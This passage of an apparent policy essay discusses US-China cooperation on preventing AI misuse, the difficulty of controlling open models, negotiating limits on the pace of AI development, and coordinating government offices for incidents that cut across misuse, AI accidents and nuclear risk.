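Preventing misuse by terrorists and criminals requires police, health and cybersecurity agencies more than nuclear negotiators. The United States and China could begin cooperating on this, since they develop most of the leading models, and other countries could join later. The main obstacle is open models, which nobody can recall after people have downloaded them. Almost all Chinese models are open, according to MacCarthy and Schonander. They advise Washington not to press China to restrict these models, because Beijing would see this as an attempt to hold back its industry. They propose joint work on safeguards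 that are harder to remove, but admit that nobody has yet solved the technical problem of making them. Until researchers do, terrorists will easily be able to use open models if a protocol only controls access to closed ones.

Washington and Beijing should negotiate the pace of AI development separately from strategic stability talks. Regulators with power over AI companies would take part, and the two sides would almost certainly argue about chips. Unofficial experts could prepare for the negotiation by working out how to verify limits, since governments can disown any of their ideas that prove unwelcome. Countries that make chips or host large data centres would have to join before a limit could work well. Russia would need to know about any agreement, but giving it a veto would make a difficult negotiation harder.

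Some events will not fit these divisions. If criminals used a stolen model to enter a missile warning network, the case would involve misuse, an AI incident and a nuclear danger. Each government would need one office that received reports from every channel and could quickly alert the other channels. Without it, the treasury might treat the intrusion as an ordinary crime for the first few hours while the rival's generals prepared for an attack.
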